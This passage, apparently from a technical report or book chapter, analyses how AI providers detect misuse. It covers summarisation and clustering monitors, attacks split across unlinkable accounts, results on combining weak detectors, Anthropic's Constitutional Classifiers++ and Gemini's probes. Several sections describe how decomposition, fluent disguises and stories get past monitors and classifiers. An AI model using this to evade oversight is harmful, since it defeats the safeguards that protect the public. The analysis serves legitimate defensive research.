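*Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026) mentions that CNN asked DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot for comment in February, but reports no reply from any of them. It also reports that OpenAI had made similar allegations against DeepSeek and other Chinese companies earlier that month. This suggests that Anthropic was not alone in its suspicions, but does not confirm its figures. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, because it competes with these companies and supports limits on chip exports to China, which it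 says the campaigns justify.

Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that on 8 September, US agencies including the FBI named six Chinese companies in a warning about distillation, among them the three that Anthropic had accused in February. China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless the next day, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. Anthropic agrees that distillation is often legitimate but objects to doing it covertly and without permission, and this part of the ministry's reply does not address whether the companies used fraudulent accounts.

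Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, reports that outside researchers saw no evidence that Moonshot had built Kimi K3 through distillation. In July, they criticised US claims about that one model, not the account traffic that Anthropic had described in February.

### Summarising a user's interactions

MMD can show that an account's requests have changed, but not what the user is doing. In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) describe a method that Anthropic uses to find out. They developed it for a feature that lets Claude operate a computer. A request to click a button on a website might come from someone testing the site or from a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. A single click looks the same in both cases, so the difference may appear only across many interactions.

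A language model first summarises each interaction, which can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, in a few hundred tokens. The summary records what the user wanted, any effects outside the conversation, and details such as the languages used. A model then reads hundreds of these summaries, usually from one user, and writes a report that describes the overall pattern, lists the kinds of use and possible harms, and cites interactions that a person can check. The model also assigns a level of harm, which determines what people review. Clio, another Anthropic system, instead groups interactions across many users.

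The instructions define known harms but also require the model to flag anything else that is clearly harmful. For example, the model flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which the instructions did not mention. An ordinary classifier trained only on listed harms might have missed these attempts.

To test the first stage, Anthropic staff compared summaries by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the original interactions, using real traffic and the company's own simulated attacks. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether the use was harmful. Sumers and colleagues don't give the number of summaries. If the 96% held for a user with 300 interactions, about 12 summaries would be too inaccurate, which is one reason for reviewers to check the cited interactions before acting. An attacker's text could also mislead the summarising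 model, so Sumers and colleagues keep its exact instructions secret.

They describe the second-stage reports as highly reliable but publish no error rates. Reviewers read each report first, and read the original interactions only if they agreed that the report indicated a possible violation. They then checked the cited interactions and a random sample of others. This can expose a false accusation, but it is less likely to reveal a harmful user whose report looked innocent.

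## Linking requests spread over several accounts

In the example of the fake hotel notice, one user asked six questions, and the running total of suspicion triggered an alarm at the sixth. If six accounts had each asked one question, no account's total would have risen above 0.3, below the limit of 1.0, and no request would have reached the blocking score of 0.8. Account baselines would also miss the attack, because a new account with one polite question has no history to compare it with and looks like any other new account.

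Attackers already divide work in similar ways. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav et al., 2026) cites a 2025 espionage campaign against thirty targets. The attackers' software gave Claude small tasks that looked like defensive security work, and Anthropic discovered the campaign by connecting evidence from separate sessions.

### Evidence that accounts belong together

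To link requests across accounts, a provider must infer which accounts the same person or group controls. It can mistake one attacker for several users, so that each part of the task still looks harmless. It can also mistake several unrelated, honest users for one attacker. Each kind of evidence can lead to either error.

| Evidence | How it can split one attacker | How it can merge unrelated users |
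|---|---|---|
| Similar content | The parts of a task differ in subject and wording | Many people ask the same questions |
| Shared network address | The attacker uses a different proxy for each account | A university has thousands of people behind one address |
| Shared payment card | The attacker uses several cards or free accounts | An employer pays for many staff |
| Timing | The attacker waits between requests | A whole class works towards the same deadline |

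Several kinds of evidence, such as the shared payment methods and coordinated timing in the 2026 distillation case, are stronger together than one alone. But even a test with a very low error rate can produce many false links. Suppose a service has 100,000 accounts, and 100 attackers control 10 of them each. The accounts form about 5 billion pairs, and the same attacker controls both accounts in 4,500 of them. A test that wrongly links one unrelated pair in a million would create about 5,000 false links, so more than half of all links would be wrong even if the test found every true one.

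False links do more damage if the provider joins them into chains. If a student's employer uses one card to pay for her account and those of its other staff, a chain of links could put the whole office in the same group as everyone at her university.

### Clio's clusters of conversations

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes how Anthropic groups conversations by content across many accounts. A language model first answers a question about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted done, and leaves out private details. Clio converts the answers into embeddings and groups them with k-means clustering, which starts with a chosen number of centre points, assigns each embedding to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats these last two steps until the groups stop changing. A model then reads sample conversations from each cluster and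 writes a title and a summary. Because there can be thousands of clusters, Clio arranges them under broader headings, which an analyst can browse as a map or a tree.

When Anthropic studies ordinary use with Clio, the system discards clusters with too few accounts, and a model removes any remaining clusters that contain private information. Safety investigations skip both steps, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts.

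One investigation turned up a large cluster in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic, though no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. Staff examined the accounts, concluded that they were automated and coordinated, and banned them. Staff also banned a group of accounts that used the same complex prompt to obtain sexually explicit role-play. According to Tamkin and colleagues, several of these attempts used formats that simple text matching would have missed.

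In a test on 19,476 synthetic conversations, Clio recovered the topic categories with 94% accuracy. Running it on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Tamkin and colleagues give no detection or false-positive rate for coordinated abuse. Anthropic does not automatically punish anyone based on a cluster alone.

The keyword accounts were relatively easy to group because they all did the same thing. When a task is divided among accounts, each account does something different, so Clio may place each part in a different cluster, among many honest requests on the same subject. Clio also runs too late to block the answer that completes the task.

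### Uplift and detectability

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, measured how much a divided task helps an attacker and how hard it is to detect. Their attacker has a weak model that answers anything and access to a strong model that refuses harmful requests. They call the benefit misuse uplift:

uplift = success rate with the strong model's help − success rate of the weak model alone

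The measure is informative only for questions that the weak model cannot answer and the strong one refuses. Brown and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite existing questions about biology and computer security into more harmful ones. They kept a question only if several capable models agreed on the answer, Claude Sonnet refused it, and weaker models usually got it wrong. About 1% met all three criteria, leaving 50 multiple-choice questions on biology and 15 on computer security.

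GPT-5 refused nearly all the biology questions when asked directly, and answered only 1% correctly. When a small open model divided the questions and combined GPT-5's answers, the success rate was 51%, compared with 19% for the best of four jailbreak methods. The gain depends on how capable the attacker's own model is. Qwen3-235B, a much stronger open model, answered 73% correctly on its own and gained nothing from GPT-5's help.

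The researchers measured detectability by comparing parts of these refused questions with parts of similar questions that models answer. When Llama Guard 3 classified each prompt alone, its AUC was 0.60 on divided questions and 0.71 on jailbreaks. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised these scores to 0.76 and 0.89.

Another defence tested judges the user instead of the prompt. It keeps up to 30 of a user's most suspicious prompts, and a model reads them together whenever a new one arrives. With Llama 3 70B as the reader, the AUC on divided questions rose from 0.71 to 0.86. Because the defence keeps the most suspicious prompts rather than the latest ones, a user cannot easily push out the evidence by sending harmless filler. But at a threshold that caught 90% of harmful users, only 13% to 19% of the alarms were correct.

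The defence also fails if the attacker switches accounts, because it needs all of a user's requests to arrive under one identifier. Brown and colleagues reply that setting up new accounts takes effort and that switching between them may look unusual. They add that Anthropic banned the accounts in the espionage campaign, although it did not say how the attackers had divided the work among those accounts.

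### Clustering requests as they arrive

In 2026, several of the same researchers presented a monitor that works across accounts. An ordinary monitor first gives each new request a suspicion score from 0 to 1. The server then computes an embedding of the request and its conversation and compares it with the centres of the existing clusters. If the nearest centre is close enough, the request joins that cluster and shifts its centre slightly. Otherwise, it starts a new cluster. This takes far fewer comparisons than checking the request against every earlier one.

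Each cluster stores its most suspicious requests. A second language model reviews them only if the new request scores high or the cluster has collected enough evidence from other sessions. The evidence is enough when at least *k* stored requests exceed a minimum score and the *k* highest scores add up to more than a set limit. Suppose *k* is 3 and the limit is 1.5. The last three requests in the fake-notice example each scored 0.6, for a total of 1.8, so they would trigger a review if they had joined the same cluster. The second model reads the stored requests together and decides whether to allow the new one.

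In one test, Brown and colleagues had a model plan computer-security exercises and split each one among separate GPT-5.2 agents, none of which was given the full task. They hid these conversations among harmless coding and web sessions. In the table, an attack counts as caught if the monitor refused any of its requests.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | What the monitor uses | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
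|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Clusters across accounts | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | One conversation | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Clusters across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Evidence from other accounts helped at both levels of harmless traffic, and about 99% of requests took hardly longer than with the ordinary monitor. The number of false refusals is still a problem. If an attack of 272 conversations is hidden among 27,200 harmless ones, a false refusal rate of 1.47% means that about 400 harmless conversations are refused. Abuse is probably much rarer than this on a real service.

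Six testers then spent two months attacking the monitor with access to its scores and clusters. They could split an attack among neighbouring clusters and delay the review by renaming files or changing their vocabulary. Ambiguous requests stayed in a cluster's memory too long and caused many false alarms. The final version therefore checks several related clusters for each request and shows the reviewer only the most suspicious entries. It also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the testers reused variants of the same prompt under different accounts. Brown and colleagues caution that an attacker who works hard to disguise the parts can still complete some of a task.

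### Two worlds with the same server log

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, ask what any monitor could achieve if attackers use accounts that the service cannot connect. They define a linkable group as the requests that a service can connect through accounts, timing, network routes or other data, and an access coalition as the requests whose answers one party can combine. Requests from one attacker's six unconnected accounts form one access coalition but six linkable groups. A shared company account may be one linkable group that contains many coalitions.

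Suppose a forbidden program needs three functions, each of which also has ordinary uses, and three accounts with no visible link each ask for one. In one case, an attacker controls all three accounts and combines the answers on his own computer. In the other, three strangers use the answers in separate projects. The requests, accounts and times are the same in both cases, so the server logs are identical. A rule that uses only these logs will therefore make the same decisions in both, assuming any random numbers it uses are also the same. If it allows all three requests, the attacker succeeds in the first case, and if it blocks any of them, it refuses an honest person in the second.

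A better classifier would not solve this problem, because embeddings, suspicion scores, summaries and the model's draft answers all derive from the same requests. They can help the service recognise what each function does, but they contain no information about who will combine the answers.

The argument does not assume that the two worlds are equally likely. If honest people rarely asked for function A, the service could block it at little cost. Sun and colleagues therefore calculate the cost from the number of harmless requests for each function. They assume that the attacker tries once and that nothing in the log distinguishes his requests from the harmless ones. To stop a task, the service has to block one of its functions, and the cheapest is the one with the fewest harmless requests. Let *D* be the sum of these minimum numbers over all tasks and *B* the number of harmless requests that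 the service blocks on average. The lowest attack success rate that any monitor can achieve is then:

attack success = max(0, 1 − *B* / *D*)

Their main dataset has 11,393 harmless requests, and *D* is 1,998. Even if the monitor knew exactly which function each request provided, blocking 1% of the harmless requests, or about 114, would leave attack success at about 94%. To stop every task, the monitor would have to block 17.5% of the harmless requests.

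Defenders can refuse far fewer harmless requests if honest users have stable, recognisable accounts. When harmless requests for each function came repeatedly from the same group and the attacker always appeared as a newcomer, blocking newcomers stopped every attack and refused about 0.8% of harmless requests. However, if attackers can keep trying after a block, their chance of eventually succeeding approaches certainty at any fixed low rate of false blocks.

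### Tests with matched harmless requests

Sun and colleagues also tested working monitors. They generated programming tasks with a forbidden purpose and kept a task only if two commercial models refused it and a local model could not complete it alone but could divide it into requests the service would answer. They then created matched requests for the same functions in harmless contexts. The main dataset contains 91 tasks and the 11,393 matched requests. For each function, the researchers varied which of the interchangeable requests belonged to the attacker, so a monitor could not succeed by recognising one style of wording.

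A policy counted as acceptable if it blocked at most 1% of matched requests and at most 0.5% of unrelated ones. None of the ten policies tested both stayed within these limits and stopped the attacks. On the held-out part of the main dataset, the best acceptable policy let 97.6% of attacks succeed. On 23 separate tasks from 11 families that the monitors had not seen before, at least 99% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt under every acceptable policy.

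One of the policies was *TwinGate* (2026), an earlier monitor that two of the same researchers helped develop for traffic without usable account data. It compares each request with earlier ones from all users and can reuse the decision on a similar one. The table gives results for TwinGate and six other policies on the unseen families.

| Policy | Attack success | Matched requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
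| No monitor | 100% | 0% |
| Clustering with a language-model judge | 100% | 0% |
| TwinGate's comparison with all earlier requests | 100% | 0% |
| Safety classifier that judges each request alone | 99.0% | 0.3% |
| Judge that also reads descriptions of forbidden tasks | 48.6% | 19.0% |
| Judge that reads a summary of related earlier requests | 2.5% | 64.7% |
| Exact knowledge of every function, with one record for all users | 0% | 25.5% |

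The clustering policy is modelled on Brown and colleagues' monitor, which did much better in its own test. Much of the difference probably comes from the harmless traffic. Brown and colleagues used general coding and web sessions, while Sun and colleagues included many honest requests for exactly the functions the attacker needed. Sun and colleagues also ran all the language-model judges on a small, 2-billion-parameter model, and the clustering judge scored attack requests and matched requests almost the same. The clustering policy's 100% is therefore weak evidence about what a stronger judge could do. The last row is better evidence for the general limit, since that policy made no mistakes about what a request provided and still had to block a quarter of the matched requests.

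The result also depends on how many honest users want the same functions. When there was only one matched request for each attack request, two acceptable policies reduced attack success to 40% and 65%. Public data do not show how common such requests are on real services. All the tasks were synthetic computer security examples, so results may differ for other subjects.

The proof applies only to identities that the service cannot link, and it excludes evidence outside the request log, such as a verified identity or a trusted report of what someone did with an answer. Sun and colleagues name payment and timing as possible linkage evidence but do not measure how well either would work. An attacker who reuses a payment card is easier to catch than the attacker in the proof. The distillation case suggests that even operators of thousands of accounts make such mistakes, but it gives no evidence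 about operators who avoided them.

### Stronger identity, restricted access and control over answers

Sun and colleagues suggest several remedies that add evidence or limit what an attacker can combine. One is stronger identity checks. Banks already have to verify their customers, and the 2025 benchmark paper suggests that model providers could use those rules to establish who is behind an account. Such checks would shut out people without the required documents or a bank account. They would also create a record linking names to private questions, which might deter a journalist researching a dangerous subject. A privacy-preserving credential could let a user prove that she has only one account without revealing her name. But neither measure stops someone who uses a verified customer's stolen key.

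A provider could also reserve sensitive functions for authorised users, such as security professionals whose employers it has checked. Students and independent researchers would find it harder to qualify. The restriction would have to be broad, because an attack split across accounts consists of functions that honest people request for ordinary reasons.

Fees, waiting periods and limits on new accounts make it harder for one person to use many accounts. A $5 fee per account would have cost the attacker in the distillation case about $120,000 for 24,000 accounts, but it would add only $30 to a task split across six. A fee high enough to discourage an attacker with six accounts would also exclude many honest users, especially in poorer countries. Waiting periods cost less money, but they delay every new user, and a patient attacker can open accounts in advance.

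Finally, the provider could control how people use the answers. For example, it could run generated code in a closed environment and release only approved results, so that an attacker could not assemble the parts elsewhere. But many honest customers need the code in their own systems, and this arrangement would let the provider see much more of their work. It would also offer little protection when the answer is a few paragraphs of advice, which anyone can copy or remember.

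## Combining several weak signals into one score

One request can raise several weak signals. It may use two settings that rarely appear together, its wording may be unusual, and the account's usage may have changed. None of these alone would justify blocking the request, so the provider needs a rule that combines them into a single decision.

### "Any", "all" and weighted evidence

The provider can flag a request if any detector fires, or only if all of them do. Suppose two detectors each catch 70% of attacks and flag 1% of harmless requests, and their errors are independent. The "any" rule misses an attack only if both detectors miss it, which happens in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of cases, so it catches 91% of attacks. It also flags 1 − 0.99² = 1.99% of harmless requests. The "all" rule catches 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of attacks and flags 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01% of harmless requests.

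If 100 of every million requests to a service are malicious, raising an alarm when any signal fires would produce 91 true alarms and about 20,000 false ones per million requests. Requiring all the signals to fire would produce 49 true alarms and about 100 false ones, so about a third of the alarms would be true.

Both rules treat a strong detector and a weak one alike. A provider can instead weight each signal by its likelihood ratio, which is the share of malicious requests that produce the signal divided by the share of harmless requests that do. Each detector in the example has a ratio of 0.70 / 0.01 = 70. If the signals are independent, the provider multiplies the odds that a request is malicious by each ratio in turn:

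odds after = odds before × ratio₁ × ratio₂ × ratio₃

Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is malicious, so the odds start at 1 to 9,999. If a request has rare settings, unusual wording and changed behaviour, with likelihood ratios of 20, 10 and 5, the ratios multiply to 1,000. The odds rise to 1,000 to 9,999, or about a 9% chance that the request is malicious. Software usually adds the logarithms of the ratios, which gives the same result. The odds also change when a detector raises no alert. If it misses 30% of malicious requests and raises no alert on 99% of harmless ones, the ratio is 0.30 / 0.99, which cuts the odds to about 30% of their earlier value.

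The 9% figure is correct only if the signals are independent. If all three repeat the same evidence, the provider should count that evidence only once. The chance of malice is then only 0.2%, based on a single ratio of 20.

### When detectors make the same mistakes

The travel agency's new overnight agent could trigger all three signals, which would look like three pieces of evidence but have one harmless cause. The combination is strong evidence only if different harmless events usually trigger each signal, because few harmless requests would then trigger all three. Similarly, a second detector catches more attacks only if it detects some that the first one misses.

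Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give a formula for how often two detectors miss the same attack. If they miss shares *m*₁ and *m*₂ of the attacks, and ρ is the correlation between their misses:

both miss = *m*₁ × *m*₂ + ρ × √(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁) × *m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

The correlation is 0 if the misses are independent, and 1 if both detectors miss exactly the same attacks. The same formula works for false alarms. The table shows the results for the two detectors in the example, using the same correlation for misses and false alarms.

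| Correlation | "Any": attacks caught | "Any": harmless flagged | "All": attacks caught | "All": harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 1.99% | 49% | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 80.5% | 1.5% | 59.5% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 70% | 1% | 70% | 1% |

If the signals' errors have a correlation of 0.5 instead of being independent, flagging a request when any signal fires yields only half the gain in detection, and flagging it only when all signals fire raises about 50 times as many false alarms.

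Several detectors can miss the same attack if they depend on the same feature. Phrase rules, perplexity filters and embedding distance all depend on wording, so an attacker who writes like an ordinary customer may get past all three. Alotaibi and Ahmed observed this with safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023. They sent 100 harmful requests in three forms: unchanged, with a fixed nonsense string added, and with fluent sentences that a search program chose for each request. The table shows the share of requests that each detector blocked.

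| Detector | Unchanged | Nonsense string | Fluent disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windowed perplexity filter | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Count of unusual tokens | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Probe on a middle layer | 89% | 22% | 0% |
| Probe on an early layer | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| Safety classifier | 98% | 98% | 96% |

Four of the five detectors missed every fluent attack, so detection depended almost entirely on the classifier. It reduced the success rate of an attacker who knew the defence from 74% to 3%. When the attacker was instead a language model that rewrote its own prompts, the classifier let 19% of attacks through.

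Two detectors can fail on the same requests without working alike, because some harmful requests are easier to get answered whatever the safeguard. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that accounting for these differences between requests removed 71% of the correlation within pairs that did not include the classifier. No pair failed together clearly more often than two runs of the same attack on the unprotected model did. But the attacker had adapted the prompts to each safeguard separately, so these correlations do not meet the formula's assumption that both detectors receive the same prompt.

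Adding up individual error rates can also mislead. Alotaibi and Ahmed's full set had seven safeguards. Based on the rates for single safeguards, the full set would be expected to refuse 60% of the harmless test prompts, but it refused 83%. One possible reason is that some safeguards change the prompt before the model answers it. The test prompts resembled harmful ones, so the rate on ordinary traffic should be lower.

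### Measured combinations

The "any" rule, which flags a text if any detector fires, works worst when detectors catch the same attacks but raise different false alarms. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found something close to this in *WAInjectBench*, when they tested five text detectors on injections aimed at web agents. The best single detector, GPT-4o acting as a judge, caught 28% of the attacks and flagged 0.1% of the harmless texts. The "any" rule raised these figures to 31% and 1.7%, a gain of three percentage points in detection with about 15 times as many false alarms.

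A majority vote raised no false alarms, but it caught only 6% of the attacks. Two of the five detectors caught nothing, so a majority required all three of the others to agree.

Combining detectors can help more when they use different evidence. The five text detectors together caught about 1% of malicious pop-ups, while GPT-4o caught 75% of them from screenshots. Some attacks without explicit instructions still escaped nearly every text and image detector. *Send a SCOUT First* (2026) found a similar pattern. Its detectors made different mistakes on many inputs, so a program could use these differences to choose suitable detectors for each input. However, their misses were concentrated in one category of hidden attacks.

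Developers don't always allow for overlapping evidence. The software that Munirathinam tested takes the highest detector score and adds a bonus, which, according to the paper, counts correlated signals twice. Combining detectors still helped in one test of 20 attacks that were too short for the style signal to examine. That signal caught none of them, but the full set of detectors caught all 20, and 14 with its trained classifier switched off. The attacks targeted only the style signal, so the result is weak evidence of how the full set would perform against an attacker who adapts to all of it.

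Another problem with weighted rules is that a detector's likelihood ratio changes with the kind of attack. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), Prompt Guard 2 missed 1% of jailbreaks but 53% of direct injections, and it was almost completely confident when it was wrong. A weighted rule could count this confidence as strong evidence that a request is harmless. If the rule gave the detector's low score a ratio of 0.001, that score would cancel all three signals in the earlier example. The provider can avoid this by limiting how far any one detector can lower the total.

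### Cascades

Running every detector on every request takes a lot of compute. A cascade runs a lightweight detector on all traffic and passes only suspicious requests to a second detector that needs more compute. Suppose the first detector passes on 90% of attacks and 5% of harmless requests, and the second flags 95% of the attacks and 1% of the harmless requests it receives. If attacks are rare, the second detector runs on only about 50,000 of every million requests. The cascade catches 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% of attacks and flags 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.05% of harmless requests.

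The 10% of attacks that the lightweight first detector misses never reach the heavier second one, so the cascade can catch at most 90% even if the second detector is perfect. This cascade is an "all" rule, since both stages must flag a request before the system blocks it. The provider can miss fewer attacks by setting a low threshold in the first stage, where a false alarm only leads to one more check.

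The provider also has to measure the more compute-intensive detector's errors on the requests that reach it. The first detector has already removed most of the obviously harmless ones, so a false-positive rate measured on ordinary traffic would probably be too low.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade that Anthropic developed against jailbreaks seeking help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The cascade grew out of an earlier system with one classifier for the prompt and another for the answer. An attacker could get a request past the prompt classifier by scattering it through harmless material. They could also have the model answer in coded language that made little sense without the prompt, which the answer classifier did not receive.

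These disguises also made the answers worse. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% with one disguise and to 49% with another. The gap suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

The researchers replaced the two separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with its prompt while the model is still writing. It needed about 50% more computation than the old pair. They then built a cascade in which a smaller classifier, using about a third as much computation, passed about 10% of the traffic to the exchange classifier. Because the smaller classifier read every exchange, it still accounted for about 77% of the cascade's computation.

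The final version uses a probe for the first stage. As with probes for embedded instructions, it reads activations that the main model computes anyway, so it adds almost no cost. It averages its score over neighbouring tokens, which prevents one odd token from triggering it. If the score passes a threshold, a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too, and the system combines their results:

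final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Each score is the logarithm of the odds that the exchange is harmful. The final score is a weighted average, with weights that add up to 1. If both scores are 3, the final score is also 3, whereas adding them as independent evidence would give 6. Averaging avoids counting shared evidence twice, but it gives no extra weight to agreement between independent scores.

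Cunningham and colleagues tested such combinations on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks by human testers. The probe and the Haiku-based classifier together missed fewer attacks than either alone, and fewer than a pair of separate classifiers that required more compute. Their scores were also less correlated than those of the two separate classifiers, which supports the view that combining detectors helps more when their errors differ. The researchers chose the weights for these comparisons on the test data, although equal weights did almost as well.

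Anthropic also paid people to attack each complete system. A weakness counted as serious if a single method got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions and each answer was at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious weaknesses found | Live requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
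| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Cascade of probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

The final system uses about one-fortieth as much computation as the exchange classifier, partly because of newer models and faster software.

The evidence on security is less certain. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system, and none found a method that answered all eight questions at the required level of detail. They found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts. At the original system's rate, they would have found only about four, so chance could explain part of the difference. The systems also protected different Claude models, and Anthropic changed some of the questions and rewards between rounds. Experts outside the paid programme found methods that worked across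 the questions against the cascade of two classifiers, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

In a month-long trial on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe passed along about 5.5% of the traffic, and the final system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with 0.38% for the system Anthropic described in 2025, but their own version of that older design refused only 0.073%. They do not report how many of the refusals were mistakes, so 0.05% is not a false-positive rate.

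### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and Google has deployed such probes in Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested the probes on user inputs only, so it did not cover attacks that become clear only in the model's answer.

Their cascade accepts a request if the probe's score is at or below a lower threshold, flags it if the score is at or above an upper one, and sends anything in between to a language model to judge. For example, if the thresholds were 0.2 and 0.9, the system would accept a request that scored 0.1, flag one that scored 0.95 and send one that scored 0.5 to the language model. Flagging high scores directly saves language model calls on obvious attacks, but it also means the language model can't correct the probe's most confident false alarms.

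To compare systems, Kramár and colleagues used a weighted error in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack. Sending about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone, although the uncertainty was large. Beyond a certain point, sending more requests to Flash increased the error.

The next table shows the error rates of three probes and Flash on different kinds of input. The researchers selected the windowed probe for further tests.

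| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Attacks hidden in stories missed | Ordinary coding requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple averaging probe | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% | 1.1% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 43.4% | 0.3% |
| Windowed probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% | 0.3% |

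The simple probe averages its score over the whole prompt, so it misses short harmful requests in long prompts, as a whole-prompt perplexity filter does. The attention probe learns which tokens to weight most heavily, but it also missed these requests when trained on short prompts. The windowed probe computes weighted averages over ten tokens at a time and keeps the highest, which solved most of the problem without training on long prompts. Training the attention probe on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much.

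As with DeFuse, keeping the highest value can cause false alarms on long inputs. One probe that used the highest-scoring individual tokens caught every long attack but flagged 82% of harmless long prompts.

The windowed probe still missed about a quarter of the multi-turn attacks and more than two fifths of those hidden in stories. Flash missed fewer of both, but the cascade sends it a request only when the probe's score is inconclusive. If a story lowers that score far enough, Flash never receives the request. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

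## From a flag to an action: review, blocking and data retention

Once the provider has a combined score, it has to decide what to do about a suspicious request. It can record the flag and answer as usual, or take stronger action, up to cutting off a whole company's access. The table lists the main responses, from mild to severe, and how each affects an honest user when the flag is wrong.

| Response | What the provider does | Cost of a mistake |
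|---|---|---|
| Log | Records the flag and answers normally | None at first, but later flags may add up |
| Add instructions | Adds text to the system prompt to steer the answer | An unexplained, more cautious answer |
| Change the model | Uses stricter refusal rules or a less capable model | More refusals or poorer answers |
| Hold the answer | Runs another check before showing any text | A delay |
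| Stop the answer | Returns an error or a refusal | A lost answer |
| Human review | Has an employee read the flagged text | A loss of privacy |
| Warn | Sends a notice, often with a deadline | Time spent replying |
| Suspend | Blocks an end user or a whole organisation | Loss of the service |

A provider can also turn off a single feature. Before Anthropic released the feature that lets Claude operate a computer, it concluded that the feature could help people produce spam. It therefore prepared a way to turn the feature off for accounts that showed signs of misuse, while letting them keep using the rest of Claude.

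### How certain a flag must be

A weak signal can justify a second check without justifying a suspension, because a mistaken suspension does far more damage. Let *p* be the probability that a flagged request is malicious. If acting on a malicious request prevents harm *H*, and acting on an innocent one causes harm *C*, the provider should act when:

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, which means *p* > *C* / (*H* + *C*)

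The request with three weak signals had about a 9% chance of being malicious. Suppose that a malicious request would do 100 units of harm, that a short extra check would do 1 unit of harm to an honest user, and that a suspension would do 50. The check is worthwhile if the chance of malice is above 1/101, or about 1%, and the suspension if it is above 50/150, or about 33%. At 9%, the provider should check the request but not suspend the account.

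A 33% threshold is too low for suspension if a milder response would prevent most of the harm. If stopping this one answer prevents 90 of the 100 units of harm, suspension can prevent only the other 10, so the threshold rises to 50/60, or 83%. If the request could instead do 10,000 units of harm and no milder response would work, the threshold falls to about 0.5%.

Repeated flags on one account can also share a harmless cause. If a detector flags 30% of a toxicologist's questions about poisons, 50 such questions will put about 15 flags on her account.

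### Repeated flags and safety identifiers at OpenAI

OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. If an organisation's requests repeatedly reach a high risk level, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If these requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, the organisation loses access to GPT-5. OpenAI does not publish the risk levels or how many flags count as repeated.

Under this rule, one customer of the travel agency could cause all the others to lose their assistant. Safety identifiers let OpenAI act against that customer alone. It may first hold back her streamed answers for extra checks. If it is highly confident that a violation occurred, it blocks her identifier, and every later GPT-5 request with that identifier returns an error. OpenAI currently applies such blocks to risky biological or chemical activity, and says it cannot unblock an individual identifier.

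A customer whom OpenAI blocks by mistake could therefore return only if the agency gave her a new identifier. A dishonest agency could do the same for a fraudster. OpenAI asks developers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, but it depends on their cooperation because they control the identifiers. For visitors who have not logged in, OpenAI accepts a session ID, but a visitor could escape a block on that ID by starting a new session. OpenAI recommends requiring a login and says that asking for a credit card or identity card reduces the risk further.

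Under different rules for cybersecurity, OpenAI may temporarily withdraw access to its more capable cyber models when suspicious activity passes a threshold. If the application sends no identifiers, the whole organisation may lose access. If it does, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Customers who want access back before the seven-day period ends can contact support.

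People who share one login have no such protection, because OpenAI cannot tell which of them sent a request. OpenAI may also close accounts whose owners share logins or API keys in ways its terms forbid. No outsider has measured how many honest users these rules block, or how many blocked users return under a new name.

### Stricter limits for higher-risk accounts

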